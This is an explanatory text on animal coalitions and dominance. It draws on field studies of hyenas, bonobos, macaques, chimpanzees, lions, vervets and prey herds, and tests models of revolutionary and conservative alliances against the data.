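Most changes in a hyena's rank come from other animals joining or leaving the hierarchy, not from challenges. Strauss (2023), in *Demographic turnover can be a leading driver of hierarchy dynamics*, followed 350 hyenas for as long as they belonged to their clans. Arrivals and losses of other animals moved a hyena by an average of 5.7 percent of the hierarchy, while overtaking moved it by only 1.0 percent. In a clan with 50 ranked members, that is nearly three places compared with half a place. Hyenas generally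 move down, because the young of higher-ranking females enter the hierarchy above everyone their mothers outrank. A female in tenth place falls to thirteenth if three more animals enter above her than die or leave, even if she never loses a fight. Only the top female escapes this, since no newcomer can inherit a place above her. A female may therefore gain a few places in a successful revolt and later lose them to other females' daughters.

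A revolt also replaces the top female without ending the privileges of top rank, so these coalitions are revolutionary but not levelling. The new top female eats first, as the old one did, and passes the privilege to her own offspring.

Hyena clans do not fit easily with the alliance simulation by Gavrilets and colleagues. When young animals in that model copied their elders' friendships faithfully, a single alliance could absorb the group and success became much more equal. Young hyenas inherit their mothers' social ties and rank, yet clans remain very unequal. The simulated animals had no rank to inherit, which may be why copying social ties helped to equalise their groups but helps to keep hyena clans unequal.

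### Bonobos: unrelated females against larger males

Hyena allies are mostly relatives, so their support could depend on kinship. Female bonobos in a community, by contrast, are mostly unrelated, because females usually leave the community where they were born while males stay. Males are larger than females but often give way to them.

*Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses data from six wild communities, covering 30 combinations of community and year. Females won 1,099 of the 1,786 one-to-one conflicts with males in which one animal submitted, or about 61.5 percent. Males were the targets of 85 percent of female coalitions, a figure that some press reports wrongly gave as the share of conflicts females won.

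Communities varied widely around the average. Females won 18 percent of their conflicts with males in the Ekalakala community in 2016, but all of them in the Eyengo community in 1998. A male held the highest rank in 8 of the 15 community-years for which detailed coalition records were available.

The frequency of coalitions varied just as much. Females in the Kokoalongo community formed one every 11 days of observation on average, and those in Fekako formed one in about 200 days. Females won more of their one-to-one conflicts in the communities and years in which they formed coalitions more often. Surbeck and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that frequent fights among males leave some so used to losing that they also lose to females. The other was that a male can't monopolise females when several show signs of fertility at once. Neither the proportion of males nor the overlap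 in females' fertile signals predicted how often females won.

The evidence for the link with coalitions depended on the statistical model. When the model assumed that coalitions had the same effect in every community, a link that strong was very unlikely to arise by chance. When the model allowed the effect to differ between communities, the estimated average effect barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.72, but the uncertainty more than doubled. If there were no real link, chance would produce one that strong about 6 times in 100. The evidence was also weaker when Surbeck and colleagues measured power by the share of males that each female outranked. The estimates all point the same way, but data from five communities can't establish how large the effect is or whether it is general.

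Causation might also run the other way, with females more willing to gang up on males they already dominate. To find out, observers would need to record whether females began winning more conflicts before or after coalitions became common.

Coalitions could affect later one-to-one conflicts, because a male that several females have chased away has reason to avoid a fight with any of them. Serious injuries seem uncommon. Of 57 attacks by female coalitions on males in two communities, two may have caused an injury. But some males stayed away from the community for days or weeks afterwards, and presumably lost chances to mate.

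At Wamba, a site outside the main dataset, females mostly formed coalitions after a male had been aggressive towards one of them. In two other communities, they usually did so after a male had been aggressive towards their young. If these coalitions leave males worse off for being aggressive, they could select against male aggression, but Surbeck and colleagues had no data on whether aggressive males fathered fewer young. Some studies also suggest that females get first access to food, so in bonobos, too, cooperation may change which animals take food from others.

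Classifying coalitions by rank can understate how often physically weaker animals join forces against a stronger one. In the bonobo community of Kokoalongo in 2020, every female outranked every male, so any female coalition against a male counted as conservative, even though he was probably larger than each of his attackers. If the males had ranked higher, the same attack would have counted as revolutionary. Once weaker animals have risen in rank by joining forces successfully, their attacks on stronger animals are no longer classed as revolutionary.

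### Why female coalitions don't predict female dominance across species

If coalitions give females power over males, we might expect females to be dominant in the species where they form coalitions. Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, tested this and four other explanations with data from 253 studies of 121 primate species. Of the 151 populations with suitable counts of contests, females won more than 90 percent of contests against males in 20, males won more than 90 percent in 25, and neither sex did in the other 106.

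Females were no more dominant in species where they form coalitions or where the females in a group are more closely related. The best-supported explanation was how much control a female has over when and with whom she mates. If a male can't force a female to mate, he may do better by giving way to her than by fighting. Females were strictly dominant in 53 percent of monogamous species and in none of those where one male monopolises several females. They were also more dominant in species that live in trees, where a female can escape a male more easily.

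Body size also mattered. In species where the sexes are the same size, females typically won 84 percent of contests. When the size difference was moderate, either sex could be dominant, but dominance shifted rapidly to males once they were more than 50 percent heavier.

If fighting ability is proportional to weight, then by Ihara's formula a male 50 percent heavier than a female would beat her in 60 percent of fights, but two females with a synergy of 1 would beat him in 57 percent. Yet males usually dominate in species where they exceed this 50 percent threshold. This suggests either that females in these species seldom combine against males or that fighting ability increases faster than weight, for example because larger males also have longer canines.

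In the same comparison, females won an average of 92 percent of contests in pair-living species and 82 percent in solitary species, but only 18 percent in group-living species. Females were thus most dominant where they had the fewest potential allies. Huchard and colleagues think this is partly because females that don't tolerate other breeding females evolve to be highly competitive, and then win against males too.

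All this can be true even if coalitions help females wherever they occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that in species with very large males, females win 5 percent of contests without coalitions and 15 percent with them. In species where the sexes are equal in size, they win 80 percent without coalitions and 85 percent with them. Suppose also that males are very large in four out of five species with female coalitions, but in only one out of five species without them. Females would then win an average of 29 percent of contests in species with coalitions and 65 percent in species without. A comparison across species would make coalitions look harmful, although they help females in both kinds of species.

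The bonobo study avoids this problem because it compares communities of the same species, in which body size and the mating system are much the same. It addresses the narrower question of whether females have more power when they form more coalitions. The comparison across species found that coalitions generally don't explain why females dominate males in some primates and not in others.

The two studies also measured coalitions differently. Huchard and colleagues recorded whether females of a species form coalitions, but not how often they do so or against whom. In many species the targets may be other females, as they mostly were in the Mara hyenas. Huchard and colleagues suggest that coalitions are an unusual or partial route to female power in bonobos, and that in hyenas coalitions combine with females' complete control over mating.

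The evidence for reproductive control also has limits. Huchard and colleagues tested one trait at a time, but the traits tend to occur together. Monogamous primates, for instance, often have males and females of similar size, so either trait could explain the pattern. One result also went against their prediction, since females were more dominant in species where fewer of them are fertile at the same time.

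### Which coalitions male primates form

Males compete for matings as well as food and rank, so their coalitions are a more direct test of the three-animal models. Ihara compiled 19 sets of records on nine species, seven of them macaques. The records include about 2,400 coalitions, half of them from a single study of bonnet macaques.

| | Conservative | Bridging | Revolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
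| All records | 1,141 (48%) | 834 (35%) | 425 (18%) |
| Bonnet macaque study | 594 (50%) | 435 (37%) | 159 (13%) |
| All other records | 547 (45%) | 399 (33%) | 266 (22%) |

If two partners and a target came together at random, the target would be equally likely to rank above both partners, between them or below both. Revolutionary coalitions, in which the target outranks both partners, are therefore only about half as common as expected by chance, or two thirds as common if the bonnet macaques are excluded. Males more often use allies against a male that ranks below both partners.

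However, revolutionary coalitions were the most common type in 5 of the 19 sets of records. In Barbary macaques, they made up 8 to 58 percent of coalitions in different studies, so the proportion isn't fixed for the species. The two sets of chimpanzee records contain only 32 coalitions in total, too few to say much about what is typical.

Revolts might be rare because low-ranking males can't win them, because they don't trust each other to take part, or because high-ranking males avoid provoking them. The counts don't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against some of the models. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt predicted that coalitions of two against one would always be revolutionary, but more than four fifths of those on record are not. The animals in their model knew only their own strength, whereas male primates that have lived together for months probably know a good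 deal about each other's strength. Pandit and van Schaik assumed that conservative coalitions bring no net benefit, so they left out the most common type.

The model by Stamatopoulos and colleagues and the third of Ihara's models fit the totals better because they allow all three types, but that also makes them difficult to refute with totals. Ihara's third model also makes the stricter prediction that, at a given synergy and penalty for losing, the two strongest animals may support each other or the two weakest may, but not both. All 19 sets contain both conservative and revolutionary coalitions. This may not contradict the prediction, because the records combine fights over different kinds of prize and don't show whether each partner would have helped the other in turn. No one has tested Ihara's prediction that coalitions should be more varied where partners divide the prize according to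 strength.

### What male coalitions do for rank

Male crested macaques on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi have an unstable hierarchy, and the top male is often soon replaced. Neumann, Kulik and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates*, recorded 128 coalitions involving 28 males in two groups. Of these, 69 percent were conservative, 19 percent bridging and 13 percent revolutionary. The researchers rated each male by his wins and losses, and compared ratings every 10 days for up to 120 days after a coalition.

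Males that took part in a coalition later had higher ratings than expected, and their targets had lower ones. The effects were largest after revolutionary coalitions. The gap between participants and targets was widest 10 to 30 days after the coalition and then gradually closed. Even a temporary rise may be valuable, because among the males present when each of 19 infants was conceived, those with higher ratings at the time were more likely to be the father.

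These coalitions seem to have been about rank, because the researchers never saw males drive a rival away from a fertile female to mate with her. Ihara therefore compared them with the first of the three models, in which both partners get the full benefit of winning and revolutionary coalitions never form. That model fits the 88 percent of coalitions that were conservative or bridging, but it rules out the 16 revolutionary ones, which had the largest effects on rank. Ihara suggests that a stronger partner may take more of the gain in rank, which would make the third model more suitable. In keeping with this, males in a revolutionary coalition rose most when their combined strength was not too great.

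Neumann and colleagues suggest that even the conservative coalitions help males keep a rank they would otherwise lose, for instance as they age, and that regular attacks may intimidate lower-ranking males enough to prevent a challenge. If so, strong males also need allies, and use them to keep weaker males from uniting against them.

The researchers counted an attack as a coalition only if the target left or fled. This excludes failed attempts, so the average benefit of joining a revolt must be lower than the one they measured. The sample of sixteen revolutionary coalitions is also very small, and males that were already rising in rank might have found partners more easily. Although coalitions predicted rank and rank predicted paternity, the study didn't trace any infant back to a particular coalition.

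Levelling coalitions are better known from baboons, which are missing from Ihara's table. East African baboons form them, but southern African ones don't. Pandit and van Schaik explained this contrast by proposing that males combine where the top male's share of paternity is already small. The contrast would look the same if coalitions were what reduced his share. The model uses the share he would have without coalitions, but observers in East Africa measure paternity in troops whose males already form them. Determining which came first would require records from the same troop before and after such coalitions began.

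### Chimpanzees: gaining by siding with the strongest

A weaker male may do better by supporting the top male than by attacking him. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* (Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues, 2021) covers 56 infants with known fathers, conceived in Gombe National Park, Tanzania, between 1980 and 2014. It counts each male's strong ties, meaning other males with whom he spent an unusual amount of time in small parties. A male one standard deviation above the average in strong ties had 63 percent higher odds of fathering a given infant, after allowing for his age, his rank and his relatedness to the mother. The result was similar after allowing for how much time he spent in company generally.

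Strong ties probably help partly through coalitions, since males with closer ties were more likely to form them. Well-connected males also tended to have coalition partners that did not ally with each other. Such a male could be useful to two rivals, and each might tolerate him to keep his support.

Males other than the top male fathered 45 of the infants. Among these lower-ranking males, a close bond with the top male raised the odds of fathering an infant by 44 percent per standard deviation, in addition to the effect of other ties. A close bond with the second-ranking male had no such effect. Earlier studies had found that top males let other males mate more often if those males groom them or support them in fights, and Feldblum and colleagues think the same concessions explain their result.

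This fits the models in which a bystander does best by backing the stronger side. It also suggests that selfishness can be limited without a revolt. A top male who depends on supporters has to leave them something, so he can't take as much as his strength alone would allow. How much he actually gives up is uncertain, because other males might sire their few young because he can't be everywhere at once, rather than because he lets them.

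Paternity at Gombe didn't fall by a constant proportion from each rank to the next, which is what Pandit and van Schaik assumed. Top males fathered 20 percent of the infants, while males at each rank from second to tenth fathered roughly 7 to 10 percent. The share therefore fell by at least half from first to second, and if it fell that much at every rank, no coalition in the model could outweigh the top male. But the other shares are so even that three lower-ranking males together would outweigh him by the model's measure. A coalition's prospects may therefore depend on how paternity is divided among the lower ranks as well as on the top male's lead.

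For males below the top, rank had no clear direct effect on paternity. Higher rank mainly benefited males that reached the top. Of the 36 males that lived to at least 16, 12 did so at some point. A coalition that lifts a chimpanzee from seventh to fourth place might gain him very little, unless it also brings him closer to the top male or to the top position.

### From winning contests to leaving offspring

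Immigrant male hyenas rank below every native member of their clan and, judged by contests won, are its most exploited adults. Yet in the Mara clans they father the vast majority of the cubs, more than the native males that outrank them. Females may take a lot of food from immigrants without making immigration a losing strategy.

Even within one species and sex, the link between rank and reproduction can vary considerably with how researchers measure rank and which aspect of reproduction they study, as White, Höner and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effect of Social Rank on Reproductive Traits Depends on Rank Metric*. For example, a female hyena might start breeding earlier because of her rank but not have larger litters.

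Selfish behaviour is stable only if it raises the actor's fitness over its whole life, so lifetime records matter most. Suppose one male takes the top position by force, fathers three infants in a year and never breeds again after a coalition drives him out. Another stays in the middle of the hierarchy and fathers one infant every two years for ten years. In a study of only the first year, the aggressive male would have three infants and the other at most one, but over their lifetimes the other would have five to his three. The macaque study lasted just over two years. The chimpanzee study lasted much longer, but it estimated each male's chance of fathering a given infant and didn't compare lifetime totals. The bonobo study didn't measure reproduction.

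Kinship also complicates the count. A female hyena that risks injury to help her sister rise in rank may raise fewer cubs herself but still pass on more copies of her genes through her sister's cubs. Researchers who counted only her own cubs would conclude that helping left her worse off. The same problem arises with an aggressive animal whose relatives share the food it takes, so researchers need to know who is related to whom before they can say whether taking by force helped it pass on its genes.

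## Field records of group against group and prey against predator

When two groups of animals compete, each animal's groupmates are potential allies, so the larger group should win if numbers matter more than individual strength. Gareta García and colleagues reviewed 33 field studies of wild animals, including wolves, lions, meerkats and monkeys. In 25 of them (76 percent), larger groups won more often than expected by chance. These included 16 of the 20 studies of contests over territory (80 percent) and 9 of the 13 over a resource such as a fruiting tree (69 percent).

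Each study counts as a single yes or no in these percentages, however many contests it covers, so they don't give the larger group's chance of winning. A study in which larger groups won 55 percent of 1,000 contests would count as a yes, but one in which they won eight of ten would count as a no, because chance could easily produce that result. The gap between the territory and resource studies is also slight, and one more yes would bring the resource studies to 77 percent. Some gap would make sense, because losing territory can harm every member for years, while losing one tree may mean a few animals miss a meal.

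Of the other eight studies, seven found no effect of group size and one found that smaller groups won more often. Individual strength may matter more in some species. Among black-and-white colobus monkeys, which live in groups of 4 to 11, the winner depends on the body size of each group's dominant male. Extra males may even be a liability if they would rather mate than fight. Among Verreaux's sifakas, a species of lemur, medium-sized groups win most often.

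### Why larger groups of vervet monkeys lose

Smaller groups won more often in the study of vervet monkeys. To find out why, Gareta García and colleagues used records from a South African reserve, where observers had recorded each group's spread in four categories, from under 20 metres to over 100. The smallest of three groups was usually 20 to 50 metres across, the middle one 50 to 100, and the largest more than 100.

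In contests among four groups, the more compact side tended to win. The estimated effect of being more spread out than the rival was −0.52, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to −0.12. If this is the change in log-odds per category, as is usual in such models, each extra category of spread lowered a group's odds of winning by about 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. The more compact of two otherwise equal groups that differed by one category would then win 63 percent of their contests.

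The analysis controlled for season and how green the vegetation was, but apparently not for group size. Since the larger groups were also more scattered, the apparent benefit of compactness might partly reflect some other advantage of small groups. Four groups are too few to separate the effects of compactness and size, and Gareta García and colleagues caution that the smallest group may have been unusual in other ways.

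In the model of groups spread over several food patches, the cost of assembling can cancel an advantage in numbers. As an invented example, suppose a contested tree can fully feed ten monkeys, and the winners share the food equally with groupmates that stayed away. Groups of more than ten have to spread over several trees. Each animal's chance of joining equals its share of the food minus the average cost of assembling.

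| Group size | Share of food per member | Average cost of assembling | Chance that each joins | Expected fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The group of ten sends more fighters to the tree than either the group of five or the group of twenty. If assembling took no effort, groups of 20, 30 and 40 would each send ten fighters. Sharing the food with absent members therefore stops the fighting force from growing with group size, and the effort of assembling makes it shrink. A large group can lose even if none of its members is trying to exploit the others.

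The result depends on equal sharing. If only the fighters ate, or if a few dominant animals could take most of the food, a large group might still bring many fighters. Real vervets have strict hierarchies that govern access to food, and dominant animals generally take part in more of these fights. It would also help to know whether vervets that stay out of a fight later feed in the tree their group has won. If they don't, Gareta García and colleagues would call them loners rather than free riders.

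### Lion prides and the males that take them over

Field records of lions cover much longer periods. *Group territoriality and the benefits of sociality in the African lion* (2009) analyses 38 years of data on 46 prides in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park. Larger prides were more likely to keep control of disputed areas and to improve the quality of their territory. Females with more neighbours survived less well and reproduced less successfully. The review *The impacts of management interventions on the sociality of African lions* reports that prides of at least four lionesses held better land, reproduced more successfully and lost fewer lionesses than smaller prides.

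Some of this advantage may come from the land itself, since a rich territory feeds more cubs. In Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater, whether a pride lasted ten years depended on how many adult females it had and how many cubs it produced (*Persistence and local extinction of lion prides in the Ngorongoro*). Cub production was highest near rivers. A pride that starts on good land can therefore grow, and its numbers then help it keep that land.

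In the Serengeti, most of the harm a lion pride suffered from its neighbours came from prides that had not recently split from it, and so were not close relatives. Hamilton's rule predicts that relatives take less from each other, but familiarity could also explain the difference, since lionesses from a recently divided pride may know each other.

Females died and suffered wounds more often when they had more male neighbours, which suggests that males attack neighbouring females to give their own pride an advantage. In *Multifaceted density dependence*, Conquet, Paniw and colleagues found no effect of nomadic males on the survival of adult females in the same park. The danger may therefore come mainly from males that already hold a pride and could enlarge its territory.

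Conquet and colleagues analysed 30 years of records on 1,347 lions, including 242 male coalitions that ranged from single males to groups of eight. Resident males survived better in larger coalitions, especially in the dry season. A coalition's ability to take over or keep a pride depends largely on its size and its rival's. After a takeover, the new males kill the cubs of the males they drove out and then mate with the females. Cooperation among the males makes this possible, and it harms the mothers and the defeated males.

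The partners don't share the benefit equally. *Selfish partners* reports 127 matings by Asiatic lions in India. In each coalition, the most successful male had about 72 percent of the matings, the next had 25 percent, and the least successful had 1 or 2 percent. A second female in the pride was fertile at the same time in only two of the 127 cases, so one male could usually guard the fertile female. Pandit and van Schaik's model of primate males likewise assumes that shares are less equal when females are fertile at different times. These figures count matings, so a genetic study of the cubs might give somewhat different shares.

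Kinship can explain why a male lion would fight for a coalition in which he hardly ever mates. *The role of kinship and demography in shaping cooperation amongst male lions* reports that in East Africa, larger coalitions with very unequal breeding always consist of close relatives, some of them effectively non-breeding helpers. Suppose two brothers would father six cubs between them, but ten if a third brother joined and helped them hold a pride for longer. With 1.5 percent of the matings, the third male could expect 0.15 cubs of his own. The other two would gain 3.85 cubs, which under Hamilton's rule is equivalent to about 1.9 cubs of his own if he is their full brother. He should therefore join unless he could father more than about 2.1 cubs by himself. An unrelated male should leave if he could expect more than 0.15 cubs elsewhere.

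Once males are in a coalition, kinship may matter less. In the playback experiments, resident males approached simulated intruders whether or not their companions were relatives. But a coalition's average success doesn't show whether joining it benefits a particular male, because one male may father nearly all the cubs.

### Chimpanzees that expanded into their neighbours' land

The Ngogo chimpanzees in Uganda's Kibale National Park killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008. Thirteen of the victims lived to the north-east, and in 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees moved into that area, enlarging their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 percent. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares births and infant deaths before and after the expansion.

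Females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. Adjusted for the number and ages of the females, the chance of giving birth in a given year was 2.3 times as high after the expansion (95 percent interval 1.3 to 4.0). An infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41 to 8 percent. At the later rates, a female who reproduced until she was 50 could expect to have 7.4 young that survived to three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates.

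More land could have raised these figures by giving each female more food and less competition for it. Infants may also have been safer, because chimpanzees from other groups often kill infants and the Ngogo males had weakened the neighbours. Wood and colleagues checked whether fruit had become more plentiful and found that the proportion of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion. Even so, this is a single community, and there was no similar community that failed to expand to compare it with. The improvement also seems large for a 22 percent gain in land, so either safety mattered a great deal or something else changed at about the same time.

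By cooperating, the Ngogo community took land from its neighbours. Males carried out nearly all the killings and fathered all the infants born at Ngogo, so on average they shared in the females' gains. In Hamilton's terms, the attacks were mutually beneficial within the community and selfish towards its neighbours. The Ngogo males could take more because they cooperated effectively, and the neighbours could have stopped them only by assembling a strong enough force.

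Males may still have been able to free ride on the attacks, since one who avoided the fighting could have fathered some of the additional infants without the risk. Wood and colleagues compared periods rather than males, so their results don't show whether the males that fought did better than those that stayed behind. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* cites death rates of 69 to 287 per 100,000 chimpanzees a year from conflicts between groups across nine communities. In a community of 154, the size of Ngogo after the expansion, that would be one death every two to nine years. These rates include the victims of surprise attacks, so the rate for attackers may be different.

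### Prey that keep others between themselves and a predator

A weaker animal facing a stronger species may not need to fight. In the selfish-herd model, it lowers its risk by moving closer to others, which reduces its domain of danger, the area nearer to it than to any other animal. Fur seals off South Africa provide a good test because they cross water where sharks ambush them. De Vos set out decoy seals with domains of different sizes and found that the risk of a shark attack was proportional to domain size. Decoys can't flee or look ill, so differences in speed or health could not explain the result.

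De Vos also watched real seals and found that they followed simple selfish-herd rules, and that groups became more compact in the dangerous water. The result could have been different. De Vos and O'Riain (2013) note in *Movement in a selfish seal herd* that in several computer simulations, animals that moved towards their neighbours formed only small herds. Large herds required more complicated rules, which many researchers thought unrealistic for real animals.

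The decoys show that a smaller domain protects its owner, but not that the danger moves to another seal. If the number of attacks stays the same, lowering one seal's risk must raise the risk to others. But if sharks attack compact groups less often, a seal that closes a gap may also protect its neighbours, which would be a by-product benefit.

King, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *Selfish-herd behaviour of sheep under threat*, used satellite tracking to follow a flock of sheep as a herding dog approached. The sheep moved strongly towards the centre of the flock, as the selfish-herd model predicts. The dog was not hunting them, so the experiment did not test whether central sheep were more likely to survive. It also covered only one flock of domestic animals.

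*Absence of "selfish herd" dynamics in bird flocks under threat* (Sankey, Storms and colleagues, 2021) reports different behaviour in pigeon flocks chased by a robotic falcon. The birds turned away from the falcon's direction of flight, but they were no more drawn to the centre of the flock than birds in the control flights. Whether they split from the flock or drew together depended on how close the falcon was. Pigeons normally fly in flocks, so without the control flights, their ordinary attraction to each other might have looked like a response to the predator.

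*Both prey and predator features predict the individual predation risk* reports an experiment on schooling fish in which those near the centre were at greater risk than those near the edge. Predators were more likely to target fish with large domains of danger, as Hamilton would have expected. A fish was safer with close neighbours on every side, wherever it was in the school. Fish that faced a different way from their neighbours were also at higher risk.

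Musk oxen that stand in a ring facing wolves, and buffalo that turn on lions, seem to do more for each other than seals or sheep do. Observers have described these formations much more often than they have measured how well they work. Lions mostly leave group hunts to their companions, but they join in against African buffalo, which single lions and small groups can't normally kill. Buffalo are therefore difficult prey, but their size and horns could explain this without any joint defence. Comparing herds that stand with herds that run would not show whether standing together protects them, because herds might stand only when their members are healthy or the predators are few. Observers would also need to know whether the animals at the front suffer more injuries, or whether each one faces outwards mainly because turning its back would be more dangerous.

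### Spotted hyenas against lions

Spotted hyenas sometimes mob lions, which are stronger and weigh about 2.4 times as much. The hyenas approach side by side with their tails bristling, calling loudly. The two species also steal each other's food. In *Lions, hyenas and mobs (Oh my!)*, Lehmann, Montgomery and colleagues studied 27 years of encounters between lions and seven hyena clans in Kenya. Hyenas formed mobs in 157 of the 761 encounters with more than one hyena present. The median mob had four members, and the largest had 28.

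The Hyena Project, a research project in Ngorongoro, states that hyenas defend their kills successfully when they outnumber lionesses by six to one. Body weight alone would suggest a lower ratio. If fighting ability were proportional to weight and synergy were 1, Ihara's formula would give three hyenas a 56 percent chance of beating one lion, and six a 71 percent chance. Either lions are stronger than their weight implies, or hyenas hold back until the odds are very good because even the winners may get hurt.

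In Kenyan records, hyenas obtained food on 26 of 93 occasions when male lions were present, although the Hyena Project says that hyenas always retreat from male lions. They succeeded only when they greatly outnumbered the lions. They also mobbed less often when males were present, in 21 percent of encounters over food compared with 32 percent when males were absent. Individual strength thus raises the number of hyenas needed to obtain food, and often deters them altogether.

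Mobbing seems to help hyenas get food. When lions held a carcass at the start, hyenas that formed more mobs were more likely to get at least 4 kilograms of meat, roughly what one hyena eats in a day. But more mobs did not clearly improve their chances of controlling the carcass at the end. The link with feeding may also be partly coincidental, because full lions may be more willing to leave, and hyenas may be bolder towards lions that seem ready to leave.

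Hyenas can sometimes get food by waiting for lions to leave. *Lion lords and sharing hyaenas* found that lions in South Africa's Madikwe reserve had elephant carcasses almost entirely to themselves while they were present, and that spotted hyenas fed when the lions were gone. In Kenya, *Determinants of hyena participation in risky collective action* found that hyenas were less likely to join a mob at an elephant or hippopotamus carcass, which lasts for days. A smaller carcass may be gone before the lions leave, so hyenas have more reason to fight for it.

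### Hyenas that join and hyenas that hold back

The Kenyan researchers also recorded which hyenas took the risk. In 4,740 records of a hyena being present when a mob formed, the hyena held back 67 percent of the time. On average, about 14 hyenas were present and between four and five joined. Of 492 individuals, 44 joined every mob they could have joined and 189 joined none, but some of these had only one opportunity. The other 259 joined some mobs and not others, which is hard to reconcile with a division into permanent defenders and free riders.

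Females, which are larger than males, were more likely to join a mob, as were hyenas in their prime. So were high-ranking males and females with relatives in the mob. Females that had exchanged greetings with another hyena in the previous five minutes had 3.2 times the odds of joining. Greeting might help hyenas coordinate, or let them test a partner's willingness before they risk a fight. Alternatively, hyenas already preparing to attack might greet more often.

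Danger affected mobbing more than hunger did. Hyenas were more likely to form a mob when more of them were present and male lions were absent. They mobbed slightly more often when prey was plentiful than when it was scarce. Mobbing may therefore have been riskier for many of the hyenas that held back than for those that joined, though some may have been leaving the work to others.

Hyenas that joined a mob had only a brief advantage at the carcass. In the five minutes after the mob, their odds of feeding were 1.75 times those of hyenas that had held back, even when the researchers allowed for age and rank. Over the whole encounter, however, joiners were no more likely to feed. Five minutes can still matter because hyenas eat very fast, but the researchers recorded only whether each hyena fed, not how much it ate.

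The danger of joining is even less certain. Lions caused at least 27 percent of the hyena deaths with a known cause in this population, but that figure includes deaths outside mobbing, since lions also kill cubs at dens and stalk adults. If each mob carried a one in 1,000 risk of death, a hyena that joined 100 mobs would have almost a 10 percent chance of dying in one of them, which could easily outweigh some extra meals. Yet such a risk would produce only one or two deaths in the 1,577 recorded cases of a hyena joining a mob, too few to measure it reliably.

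Comparing how many cubs frequent and infrequent joiners raise would not settle the matter either, because prime-aged, high-ranking females would probably raise more cubs even if they never approached lions.
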